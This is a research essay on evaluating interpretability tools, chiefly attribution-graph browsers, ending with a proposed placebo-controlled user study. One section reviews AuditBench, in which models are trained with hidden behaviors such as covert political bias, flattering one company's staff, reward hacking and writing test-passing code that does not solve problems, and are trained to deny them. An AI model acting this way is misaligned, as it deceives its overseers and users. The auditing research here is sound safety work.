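Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a result in *ADAG* that shows how someone can read a graph correctly and still be wrong about the model. They studied a prompt in which a user in a hurry has five pills left over from breakfast and can't remember which one to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, sometimes advises taking all five at once. Their software traces which neurons contribute to the response, sorts them into groups, and uses language models to label each group.

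When Arora and colleagues switched off a group labeled "medication safety deflection", the share of harmful answers fell from 28% to 0%, although the label would lead a reader to expect a rise. The share was 38% when they doubled the group's activity. With 50 answers per condition, the increase to 38% could be due to chance, but the fall to 0% almost certainly was not.

This reader has read the screen correctly. The label may describe what activates these neurons better than their effect, or the neurons may have several functions. Switching off another group, labeled "urgent medication reminders", also eliminated harmful answers, and Arora and colleagues think this group is responsible for following instructions in general.

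The substitute can also differ from the model. In the graphs that Draye and colleagues compute, the features account for only about 70–80% of the variation in the MLP outputs they replace. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed. In the original model, changing a feature can change which earlier words the model attends to, but the graph doesn't show this. Birardi and Paulo held attention fixed while computing their graphs but let it vary when they intervened on the model. They think this mismatch explains some of the failed interventions.

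The groups on the screen also leave out much of the substitute. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo calculated that 53% of the influence running from the prompt to the answer passes through grouped features in their automatic grouping, and 30% in the hand-made one. A person could therefore understand everything in the hand-made version and still not know what carries the other 70%.

Attribution graphs sometimes omit a whole step. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, examined graphs for 100 questions like the one about Dallas, keeping only the 40 to 80 or so most influential features in each. One graph had no feature for the state or country that connects the question to its answer. Someone could correctly report that the graph lacks this step but be wrong to conclude that the model skipped it, because weaker features or error nodes might carry it out.

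An evaluator can score claims about an attribution graph by looking at the graph, and claims about the substitute model by recalculating. To score claims about the original model, she needs an intervention or some other test of that model's behavior. Most user studies of interpretability tools predate attribution graphs, and the best of them tested people on the original model.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

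Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do with a new input. Their controls are still worth copying, though the experiment is dated because it used small networks that classified movie reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the "forward" test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's output and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the "counterfactual" test, participants saw an input and the model's output, and predicted its output for an edited version of the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

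Hase and Bansal did not show people explanations for the inputs they were tested on, because many explanations reveal the model's output. They also chose the test inputs so that the model was right about only half of them. Otherwise, participants could have scored well by judging the movie reviews themselves, without knowing anything about the model.

They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gives a weight to each of the words or facts that mattered most.
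- Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same output.
- The prototype method shows the most similar example the model knows.
- The decision-boundary method shows edits that would change the output.
- The composite combines all four.

The participants were 32 students with some background in computer science or statistics. Some took the test twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. Before they saw explanations, their predictions were correct about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes.

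| Explanation | Change in accuracy, reviews / incomes (percentage points) | Average rating, reviews / incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 / +11.3 | 4.78 / 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 / +5.0 | 3.86 / 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 / +1.7 | 4.45 / 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 / +5.3 | 3.85 / 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 / +0.3 | 4.47 / 5.10 |

Of these ten changes, only LIME's effect on income predictions was significant (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the ten comparisons in its group. Each combination of method and data had only about four tests, and the margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though it is better evidence against an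 enormous one.

Participants also saw the same material twice, so practice alone could have raised their scores. Most of the changes were small, so practice probably didn't help much.

In one case, Anchor's explanation did not help participants predict how the model would judge an edited review. The model had judged the original review positive, and Anchor attributed this to the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so Anchor's rule no longer applied. An attribution graph also explains the model's response to a single prompt, and a person who understands the graph may still be unable to predict what the model will do with the next prompt.

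### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Other researchers asked whether people can predict the behavior of a single unit inside a network, which is closer to what a graph browser shows. A common way to explain a unit in an image classifier was feature visualization, which generates a synthetic picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. A simpler way is to show photographs that activate it strongly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) compared the two by asking people which of two new photographs would also activate the unit. People chose correctly more often when they had seen photographs than when they had seen synthetic pictures.

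Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the test more demanding. Supporters of feature visualizations thought these synthetic pictures isolate what causes a unit to respond. For example, photographs of dogs can't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the whole face, because the two nearly always appear together, but a synthetic picture might. If so, people who see synthetic pictures should be better at predicting the effect of an intervention.

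Participants saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a new photograph, each with a square covering a different part. They had to pick the copy that would activate the unit more. The study recruited 323 online workers and analyzed data from 50 in each of five conditions, with 18 main trials per person. Four conditions used different kinds of reference image, and the control condition used none.

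With synthetic pictures, people were right 67% of the time, compared with 60% in the control condition and the 50% expected from guessing. People in the control condition could often guess that covering the main object would matter more than covering a patch of sky, and a simple rule of leaving the main object visible scored 63%. The synthetic pictures added about 7 points, and the published error bars suggest a true gain of between 2 and 12. Ordinary photographs worked about as well. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

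The text that graph browsers show for a feature is similar to these photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues' results give no reason to think a more elaborate display would have worked better, though their network classified images and they tested only one kind of intervention. Their control condition is more relevant to evaluating graph browsers, because people could also guess the Texas step in the Dallas prompt without seeing a graph.

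### Do ratings and trust follow understanding?

Hase and Bansal checked whether participants' ratings of an explanation were related to the accuracy of their predictions. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction (95% confidence interval). The range for incomes was almost the same. Both ranges are consistent with either no relationship or a modest one.

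The averages in the table above are slightly more favorable to ratings, with a correlation of about 0.6 between average rating and change in accuracy across the ten combinations of method and data. Much of this correlation comes from LIME with the income data, which ranked first on both measures. Without it, the correlation is about 0.4. Neither figure is reliable, because there are so few combinations and the changes in accuracy are so uncertain. The composite explanation had the second-highest average rating with the income data but barely improved accuracy.

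Measuring trust can be equally uninformative. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a 2020 experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas with a model that guesses people's ages from photographs. None of the explanations they tested affected how much participants trusted the model. People can judge ages for themselves, which may be why this result differs from the one Eiband and colleagues got with a diet app.

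More recent work still uses people's impressions as an outcome. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier whose answers are exact sums of contributions from concepts such as "wheel". In a user study with control groups, people found these concepts more interpretable than those from earlier methods. The exact sums are an advance because they remove the gap between the model and a substitute used to explain it. But people can find a concept interpretable without being able to predict what the classifier will do.

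### Looking for planted behavior

In all these tests, the evaluator decides what people should predict. An auditing game is more like exploration, because teams try to find a fault that the organizers have trained into a model without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues found the hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored it during training.

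The exercise measured what people achieved, and the teams had to form the hypothesis themselves. But four teams are too few to show which tools or kinds of access made the difference, since one team may have been more skilled. The organizers also cannot repeat the exercise with the same people, who now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh any number of times. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic employees only positive feedback. For each behavior, they trained some models on sample conversations and others on invented documents describing it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train every model not to confess its behavior.

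The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool, or 896 per tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many fragments of text, had the model under investigation continue them, and returned all the results. Tools that use the model's internal activity were less effective. A sparse autoencoder, which lists the features active in the model, gave little benefit overall. Another tool, which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the success rate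 to 22.3%. The altered models' responses often described faults the models didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

The sparse autoencoder did help in some cases. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation. For the easiest of these to audit, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could see features related to regulation. (The helper model's text fragments led to success in 15 of 16.)

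In another case, the model's hidden behavior was to write programs that pass particular tests without solving the problem. The investigator saw features that pointed to competitive programming problems, but asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and usually missed the behavior.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool supplies relevant evidence but doesn't help the investigator reach the right conclusion. They found three causes: the investigator used the tool too little, was distracted by noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. In two-thirds of the sessions where the plain text-completion tool was available, the investigator never used it. A study that examined only the tools' output would have missed these problems.

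### What a planted behavior leaves out

How an evaluator plants a behavior in a model can determine which tool looks best. Having the model continue text fragments had success rates above 80% on models that had learned their behavior from documents, since this tool matched the training method, but it worked much less well on models trained on conversations. Tools that examine a model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, so an evaluator who tested only that group would have recommended them. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered the average by almost 4 points.

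Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behavior may leave unusually clear traces inside it. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find. The original Llama model also has quirks of its own, so an investigator may find a real problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it.

A more basic difficulty in testing a graph browser is that evaluators who plant a behavior in a model still don't know the mechanism that produces it. Sheshadri and colleagues know that one of their models favors Russia, but not which features cause this or how they interact. They can check whether an auditor has found the behavior, but they would need interventions to judge her explanation of how it works. An evaluator could score explanations directly if she built or constrained a network so that a known series of steps produced its answers,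 but such a network would probably be much simpler than the models researchers want to understand.

The scoring also rewards guessing, because an investigator that makes one correct guess and nine false ones succeeds even if it can't identify the correct one.

These results are good evidence about what an AI investigator can do with a tool, especially because the chat-only condition serves as a control. They are much weaker evidence about people. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a tool's output as text, so it doesn't benefit from a layout that lets a person see a pattern at a glance. A person might notice the programming features and immediately suspect cheating, or might give up after three pages of noisy output. Stronger AI investigators may also use the same tools better. None of the 13 conditions included an attribution graph.

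### How researchers evaluate attribution graphs

Researchers working on attribution graphs have mostly focused on whether the graphs are faithful to the model and whether their labels are good. Some also report how long their software takes or how much it costs.

To test faithfulness, Birardi and Paulo tried to change a model's answer. For a question about a city in Indiana, they suppressed the groups of features for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota, and the model answered "Saint Paul" instead of "Indianapolis". This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. As a control, they changed the same number of random features in the same layers, which worked for 0.7% of pairs. Changing features with a similar total influence, regardless of their labels, worked for 4.2%.

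The random control is important because almost any large change can make a model drop its original answer. Random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled ones did on three of the four topics, but rarely produced the intended new answer. The labeled groups' success rates were much lower on some topics, at 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters.

Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic groups with the hand-made ones for the Dallas graph. With Texas as the target, the automatic groups worked for 40 of the other 49 states and the hand-made ones for 38. Both versions used automatic groups for the original state because nobody had labeled the other graphs by hand. The result shows that the automatic groups are about as good as the hand-made ones for controlling the model, but a group that is good for this may still be hard for a person to understand.

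Arora and colleagues scored labels by asking a language model to predict, from the label alone, which words activate a group and how the group affects the output. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. For eight groups in the Dallas graph, an expert's descriptions of what activates them scored 0.78 on average and a language model's scored 0.77. For descriptions of the effect on the output, the expert's scored 0.65 and the language model's scored 0.81.

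This comparison favors the language model because it wrote 20 descriptions for each group, and Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring one. The expert would probably have done better with 20 attempts too. Also, a description that helps one language model make predictions may not help a person.

Patel and colleagues compared feature groups made by GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. They gave a language model a group's description and asked it to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In a second test, the model had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

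| Groups made by | Finds the feature | Finds the texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, from the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random assignment | 22.1% | 54.7% |

GPT-5 mini's advantage on the feature test may be partly circular, because the model sorted the features by reading descriptions written by a language model, and the test used the same kind of descriptions. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their position in the graph. The text test, which depends less directly on these descriptions, showed no difference.

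Patel and colleagues' work comes closest to exploration. They describe circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses and want annotations that "yield insight". They had their software annotate graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, used another language model to choose ten, and found two interesting. In one, a highway begins to follow "the North", and the model continues with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text doesn't mention water. When Patel and colleagues let the model write more, it produced the name of a river, and they suggest that it was planning ahead.

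This would count as an unexpected insight under the 2005 scheme, and it includes a hypothesis. But "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so the features may reflect only what usually follows such words. Patel and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and don't compare it with what someone would have found in an unlabeled graph or in the text alone.

*DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to a model that generates images. Its evaluation again focuses on the graphs, comparing the links in 86 of them with the behavior of the original model. Before pruning, the graphs for image features had more than 10,000 nodes on average, so a reader would need help with them.

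| Work | Faithfulness | Label quality | Time or cost | Human outcome in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo | Interventions with random controls | Comparison with one hand-labeled graph | 14–24 minutes of computing per graph | None |
| Draye and colleagues | Scores for how well the substitute matches the model | Not tested | 17 hours to train a substitute | None |
| Arora and colleagues | Interventions on groups | Predictions by a language model | Not a main outcome | None, though an expert wrote labels for comparison |
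| Patel and colleagues | Interventions on the intermediate step | Two tests by a language model | About 3–61 cents per graph | None, though the researchers reviewed ten graphs |
| *DifFRACT* | Comparison with the original model | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome | None |

Testing faithfulness first makes sense, because understanding a graph doesn't help if the graph is wrong about the model. Automatic labels could also save a lot of work. But these evaluations didn't time people with and without the labels, or check whether people who used them understood the model as well as those who sorted the features themselves. Some of the time spent sorting features may be wasted, but sorting may also be how researchers come to understand the graph.

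### User studies of graph browsers

A search of one large preprint archive found no controlled user study of an attribution-graph browser. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a single search could easily miss one. Draye and colleagues evaluated the correctness of the library that includes their browser and how well it handles large models.

The closest study, *ReTrace* (2025), concerns a different kind of tool. It presents two interactive displays of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In a within-subjects study, participants used both displays and the plain text. The researchers measured comprehension, mental workload and trust, and wanted to learn whether people's trust in the answers was calibrated.

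A similar design could work for a graph browser, with a list of features in place of the plain text, but some of the comprehension questions would need to be about the original model. Someone who correctly answers questions about a reasoning trace has understood what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer. Correct answers about an attribution graph similarly show an understanding of the graph, which may not match how the original model works.

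## How to test whether a graph browser improves understanding

An evaluator could let researchers explore a model's behavior freely with a graph browser, then ask them to predict the effects of changing features inside the original model. This proposed experiment combines the open-ended sessions of information visualization with prediction tests like those of Hase and Bansal and of Zimmermann and colleagues. Its numbers are assumptions that a pilot study should replace.

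Arora and colleagues point out that earlier circuit tracing relied on researchers' ad hoc interpretations of what each feature does. Researchers can test such an interpretation by using it to make a prediction about the original model. A program can score that prediction, so the main result doesn't depend on a coder's judgment.

### What participants would do

Each participant comes in on two days, a few days apart, and uses a different tool to study a different behavior each time.

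1. Before anyone takes part, the evaluator runs every test intervention on the original model and stores the results.
2. The participant learns the tool on a practice example and starts once she can trace a path from the prompt to the answer without help.
3. She explores the model's behavior for up to 90 minutes, with no set questions. She writes down each claim about how the model works, with the probability that it is true.
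4. She closes the tool, keeps her notes, and predicts the results of 20 interventions she hasn't seen, again giving a probability for each prediction.
5. At the end of the second day, the evaluator explains what each tool was showing.

Gemma-2-2B would be a suitable model, because anyone can compute graphs for it and intervene on it. The behaviors could include naming state capitals and naming the author of the book in which a character appears. Birardi and Paulo studied both, and their labeled groups of features redirected the answer about as often for pairs of characters (77.8%) as for pairs of states, so the two behaviors seem about equally easy to control. A fixed procedure would succeed less often, since they counted the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair and tried other intervention strengths when the default failed. The evaluator should choose one combination and one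 strength in advance. For other behaviors, she could look at *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes fixed sets of altered prompts for interventions.

About half of the 20 interventions should produce the answer a naive person would expect, so that someone who always predicts success scores about 50%. Suitable failures are easy to find. Birardi and Paulo could rarely get the model to name the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, probably because it seldom gives those answers anyway. A participant who knows only geography will wrongly predict that these interventions succeed.

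Participants can type prompts into the model at any time, but they can't change its features while they explore. Otherwise they could look up the answers to the test, or discover that a graph is fake. With this restriction, the experiment measures what people learn by reading graphs, but the browser is less useful than it is in real work.

The questions also reveal some of the model's features. For example, the evaluator can't ask what happens when someone suppresses the Texas features without revealing that the model has them. Everyone gets the same questions, so this doesn't favor any tool, but it probably makes the graph's advantage look smaller than it is.

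### Testing a claim about Dallas

Suppose a participant studies the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and writes, "The model thinks of Texas before it answers." No experiment could clearly contradict this, because "thinks of" is too vague. The evaluator therefore gives every participant a template: "If someone changes the features ___ by ___, the model's answer will change to ___." The participant fills it in herself, because an evaluator who rewrote her claim might add understanding she never had.

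Her testable version might be that suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features will make the model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin." To test it, the evaluator records how active the California features are on a similar prompt about Oakland, then makes the swap in the original model at a strength already chosen using other prompts. As a control, the evaluator changes the same number of random features in the same layers.

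| Model's top answer after the swap | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| "Sacramento", but not after the random changes | Confirmed |
| "Sacramento", and also after the random changes | Not confirmed, since any disturbance has this effect |
| "Austin" | Refuted, if the same strength changes the answer on other prompts |
| Another capital, or something unrelated | The prediction is wrong, but the model may still use a Texas step |

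When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would confirm the claim for Haiku, but the evaluator would have to repeat the test on Gemma. If the participant had written that the model reaches "Austin" *only* through Texas, the evaluator would instead have to suppress the Texas features without replacing them and check whether the model still answers "Austin". It might still do so if it also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

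The Dallas example is good for training, but it makes a poor test question because many interpretability researchers have read about it and others can guess the answer. Better questions are about how the parts of the mechanism fit together. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed a group labeled "say a capital", it gave answers that weren't capitals. Someone who had only guessed the Texas step might not expect this difference.

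The evaluator should score only predictions about the model's answers, not predictions about effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues explain that, with their method, some effects of one feature on another are guaranteed to match the graph, so predicting them correctly is not evidence about the original model. They consider effects on the output the most important validation.

Someone other than the coders first removes words from the written claims, such as "node" and "link", that could reveal which tool a participant used. Two coders, who aren't told which tool each participant used, then independently decide whether each claim is specific enough to test and which stored result, if any, would show whether it is true. They make these decisions before seeing the results. The evaluator reports how well the coders agree and doesn't count untested claims as false.

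### What to compare the browser with

In one session, every participant uses the browser with the real graph. In the other, she uses one of three alternatives, which the evaluator assigns at random:

- **The same browser with a placebo graph**, which looks normal but has scrambled contents.
- **A static table** with the same features, labels, example texts and links as the real graph. The evaluator sorts it by influence on the answer and lists each feature's links under its name, because a badly organized table would be too easy to beat. Participants can scroll and search for words, as in any document.
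- **The researcher's usual tools**, such as her own scripts and prompts, without attribution graphs or interventions.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Real graph and placebo graph, both in the browser | The value of the graph's content |
| Browser and static table, both with the real graph | The value of interaction |
| Placebo graph and usual tools | Whether the browser raises confidence without improving understanding |
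| Real graph and usual tools | Whether it is worth switching to the browser |

A browser could pass one of these comparisons and fail another. If people predict just as well from the table, the graph may be valuable, but the interactive display adds nothing measurable. If they predict just as well with a placebo, they aren't learning from the graph, even if they enjoy using the browser.

Most studies of explanations have compared people who got an explanation with people who got none, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). This control is weak because explanations might help merely by making people pay more attention. The experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) could rule this out because it had an additional control group, whose members saw an uninformative heat map next to each image. A satisfaction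 survey wouldn't solve the problem, since empty explanations may satisfy users too, as *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) notes.

### How to scramble a graph

To make a placebo graph, the evaluator can change which features the links connect. She should keep the words of the prompt, the candidate answers, the number of features in each layer, and the number and strength of the links. The graph for a different prompt is the easiest placebo to make, but someone who asks about Dallas will notice at once if the graph shows features for Oakland.

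Scrambling only the links may not be enough, because a participant who sees a feature labeled "Texas" can guess the mechanism without following any links. It tests only whether the links are useful. To test the whole content of the graph, the evaluator also has to replace the revealing features with others from the same layers that fit the subject but don't give away the answer, such as features for maps or government. Birardi and Paulo similarly drew the features for their random control from outside the relevant groups.

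A placebo can also be too harmful, which makes the real graph seem more useful than it is. If the evaluator replaced the Texas features with Georgia features, the graph would point to "Atlanta", and anyone misled by it would do worse than someone with no graph. She can check for this by comparing the placebo with the usual-tools condition, since people should be about as accurate with a neutral placebo as with no graph. Before the experiment, she should also show a few researchers some real and scrambled graphs and ask which are which. If they can usually tell, she needs a better placebo.

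### Debriefing after the placebo

A placebo graph may leave a researcher with false beliefs about a model she might work on, so the consent form should state that some displays may contain altered data and that participants will find out which. The warning will probably make people more suspicious of both graphs, which may lower their confidence overall but shouldn't favor either graph much.

At the end of the second day, the evaluator asks whether anything seemed wrong with either display. She has to ask before revealing which one was the placebo, because afterward many people may remember having had doubts. She then identifies the placebo, opens the real graph beside it, and goes through the claims the participant based on the placebo, pointing out which ones the interventions contradict. Participants can withdraw their data.

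Someone who gets the placebo on the first day will believe in it until the second, which is a reason to schedule the sessions close together and to avoid behaviors that participants study in their own work. In a small field, participants are likely to know each other. The evaluator can ask them not to discuss the placebo until the study is over, but she can't ensure they comply.

### How many people the experiment needs

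Suppose the evaluator wants to detect an improvement of δ = 10 percentage points in the share of correct predictions. She assumes that scores on the 20 questions have a standard deviation of σ = 12 points. She uses a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84.

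If different people use the two tools, the number needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 144/100 ≈ 22.6

This rounds up to 23 people per group, or 46 in total. If each person uses both tools and her two scores have a correlation of ρ, the total number of people is:

*n* = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

With ρ = 0.2, this is 0.8 × 22.6 ≈ 18.1, or 19 people. Most of the saving comes from getting two scores from everyone. Even with a correlation of zero, 23 people would be enough instead of 46. (An exact calculation for a *t*-test adds one or two people to these figures.)

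Both the standard deviation and the low correlation are largely due to having only 20 questions. If someone has a 65% chance of getting each question right and the questions are independent, her score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35/20), or 10.7 percentage points. This accounts for about 79% of the variance (10.7²/12²). Real differences between people can account for only about 21%, so the correlation between a person's two scores can hardly be much higher than 0.2.

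Asking more questions would help more than recruiting people with similar skills. With 40 questions, the standard deviation would fall to about 9.3 points, and the evaluator would need 14 people per group. But the extra questions have to cover different things. If all 20 depend on whether the participant noticed the Texas step, they amount to little more than one question, and scores will vary much more than assumed. With a standard deviation of 18 points, the evaluator would need 51 people per group instead of 23. The pilot study should first measure how much scores vary.

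Each session needs a different behavior because people remember what they have learned. Repeating a behavior would do more harm here than in the layered study by Gomez and colleagues. Someone who had studied capitals with the real graph would answer the second set of questions from memory, even if the second tool was useless. She might also recognize that the placebo was wrong.

The two behaviors are unlikely to be equally difficult, so the evaluator varies which behavior goes with which tool and which tool comes first. This gives four arrangements. Assigning five people to each arrangement takes 20 people per comparison, or 60 to compare the real graph in the browser with all three alternatives. She should name the comparison with the placebo as the main one in advance. If she treats all three as equally important and divides the 5% error rate among them, she needs 25 people per comparison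 instead of 19.

### Reading accuracy and confidence together

Accuracy is the share of the 20 predictions that are right, and confidence is the average probability participants assigned to their predictions. The browser could raise both, only one or neither compared with the researcher's usual tools.

| | Confidence up | Confidence flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy up** | People learned something and noticed that they had. | People learned more than they realized. Ratings alone would have missed the benefit. |
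| **Accuracy flat** | People feel better informed but can't predict the model any better. | The study found no benefit. The questions may have been too easy or too hard. |

If accuracy and confidence both rise, the evaluator still has to compare the increases. A browser that adds 5 points of accuracy and 20 points of confidence makes well-calibrated people overconfident. If people were overconfident to begin with, a rise in accuracy without a rise in confidence brings their confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

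The same result means something different when the real graph is compared with the placebo. If people are more accurate with the real graph but no more confident than with the scrambled one, a developer can't use their confidence to judge whether the graph is any good.

These invented results show how the comparisons fit together:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, real graph | 70% | 80% |
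| Browser, placebo graph | 60% | 78% |
| Static table | 68% | 70% |
| Usual tools | 61% | 65% |

The real graph's content adds 10 points of accuracy. Interaction adds only 2 points, which could easily be chance, but it raises confidence by 10 points. The placebo raises confidence by 13 points over people's usual tools without improving accuracy. A team with these results should keep computing attribution graphs, but it would have little reason to prefer the browser to the table, whose users were better calibrated.

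"Flat" is the hardest word to justify in any of these results. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of an energy forecasting model, with two language models standing in for human readers. In one experiment, the readers judged how large the error in each forecast was:

| Information given | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
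| The forecast and its inputs | 36% | 3.3 |
| Also numerical explanations and performance figures | 42% | 3.8 |
| Also a written explanation | 39% | 3.9 |

Lukassen and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy. They also calculated the probability that the true effect was too small to matter, which they defined as within roughly 5 percentage points of zero. They required a probability of 95% to conclude that an effect was practically zero, but got 35% when comparing the fullest information with the least. The experiment was therefore too imprecise to show whether the information was useful.

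The proposed experiment has the same weakness. With 20 people using both tools, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side of the observed difference. If the observed difference is zero, the evaluator can rule out a gain of 10 points but not one of 5. If the true difference is zero, she would need about 79 people to have an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 5 points.

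A graph browser could make people more confident without improving their understanding. Lukassen and colleagues found across their experiments that explanations raised readers' confidence but not their accuracy, and a placebo control indicated that this was due to the presence of text rather than its content. Their readers were not people, so the results don't show how human participants will respond, but they are a reason to run the placebo condition with them.

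### Too few experts, too little time

Finding 60 people who can read an attribution graph may be the hardest part of the experiment. The evaluator could recruit graduate students in machine learning and train them. Gomez and colleagues defend using non-experts because it allows a larger sample, though they expect shallower insights. That trade-off is less attractive here because students might do badly only because they struggle with the controls. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface is fairly complex and takes time to master. A clear benefit for students would be encouraging, but experts might benefit even if students did not.

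Having many language models take the test would be a cheap way to find questions that are unclear or that someone can answer without a graph, though the models can't replace the human participants.

People may also try harder with a new tool or expect more from it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes experiments that looked for such an effect by telling people that an adaptive AI was supporting them while they solved word puzzles, although the puzzles were no easier than before. Comparing the real and placebo graphs largely avoids this problem, since both appear in the same new browser with the same introduction. The problem remains when the browser is compared with people's usual tools, because novelty could favor the browser or familiarity could favor the old tools, and the evaluator can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

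Ninety minutes is also a short time to annotate a graph by hand. The evaluator could save time by having a language model label and group the features beforehand, and use the same labels in the browser and the table. In a small side study, some participants could group the features themselves, to check whether the others miss something by not doing so. Longer sessions would be better still, if participants are willing.

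### Interventions outside the model's normal range

Testing a prediction can put the model into a state that it might never reach in normal use. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, although these features are never negative when the model runs normally. If the model then gives a strange answer, a participant who fully understands its ordinary behavior may still have predicted something else. The answer key would correctly record the effect of the intervention, but it would be a misleading guide to how the model normally works.

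*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often push a model's internal activity away from its natural distribution. Depending on the network, this shift may have no effect on the conclusion, or it may produce behavior that gives little evidence of how the network normally works.

The evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing questions carefully. She should use the smallest change that works and, where possible, set features to values recorded on a real prompt, such as the values of the California features on the Oakland prompt. She can also drop any question whose answer changes when the intervention is slightly stronger or weaker, or whose result also appears after random changes. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, swapping in features for something other than an American state sometimes took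 a larger change, so she should be more suspicious of those questions.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers another possible solution, manifold steering. The usual method moves the model's activity in a straight line between two states, which can pass through states the model never produces on its own. Manifold steering instead follows a curved surface fitted to activity the model does produce. This seems promising for answer keys, but the evaluator would have to show that it works for the behaviors in her test.

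The researcher can also include questions that need no intervention, such as whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly. If the browser helps people answer these too, the result doesn't depend on the artificial states that interventions create. If it helps only with questions about interventions, people may have learned how the model responds to being disturbed but little about how it ordinarily works.

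### Discoveries that no question covers

The evaluator chose the 20 predictions, so they can miss what a participant learns, as benchmark tasks can. A participant might discover that the model treats capitals of small states differently and get no credit, because none of the predictions tests this. If the browser mainly helps people make such discoveries, the main result will show no improvement even though the tool works.

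At the end of each session, the participant picks the three most important claims she has written, and the evaluator designs a new intervention for each one that the stored results don't settle. With 60 people and two sessions each, this could mean up to 360 interventions. Running them on a model as small as Gemma takes little computing, but designing them would take someone weeks, so it would be more realistic to test a random sample of claims from each condition. An expert who doesn't know which tool the participant used or how the test came out can then rate how much each claim would matter if it were true.

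For each tool, the evaluator can report how many important claims survived testing and what share of the tested claims were false. These figures will be less precise than the prediction scores, and some good ideas will be too broad for any single intervention to test. If the two measures give different results, for example because browser users make no better predictions but produce twice as many confirmed discoveries, she should report both. A researcher might reasonably want such a browser as a source of hypotheses, even though it doesn't help her predict the model.

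### A cheaper version for a small team

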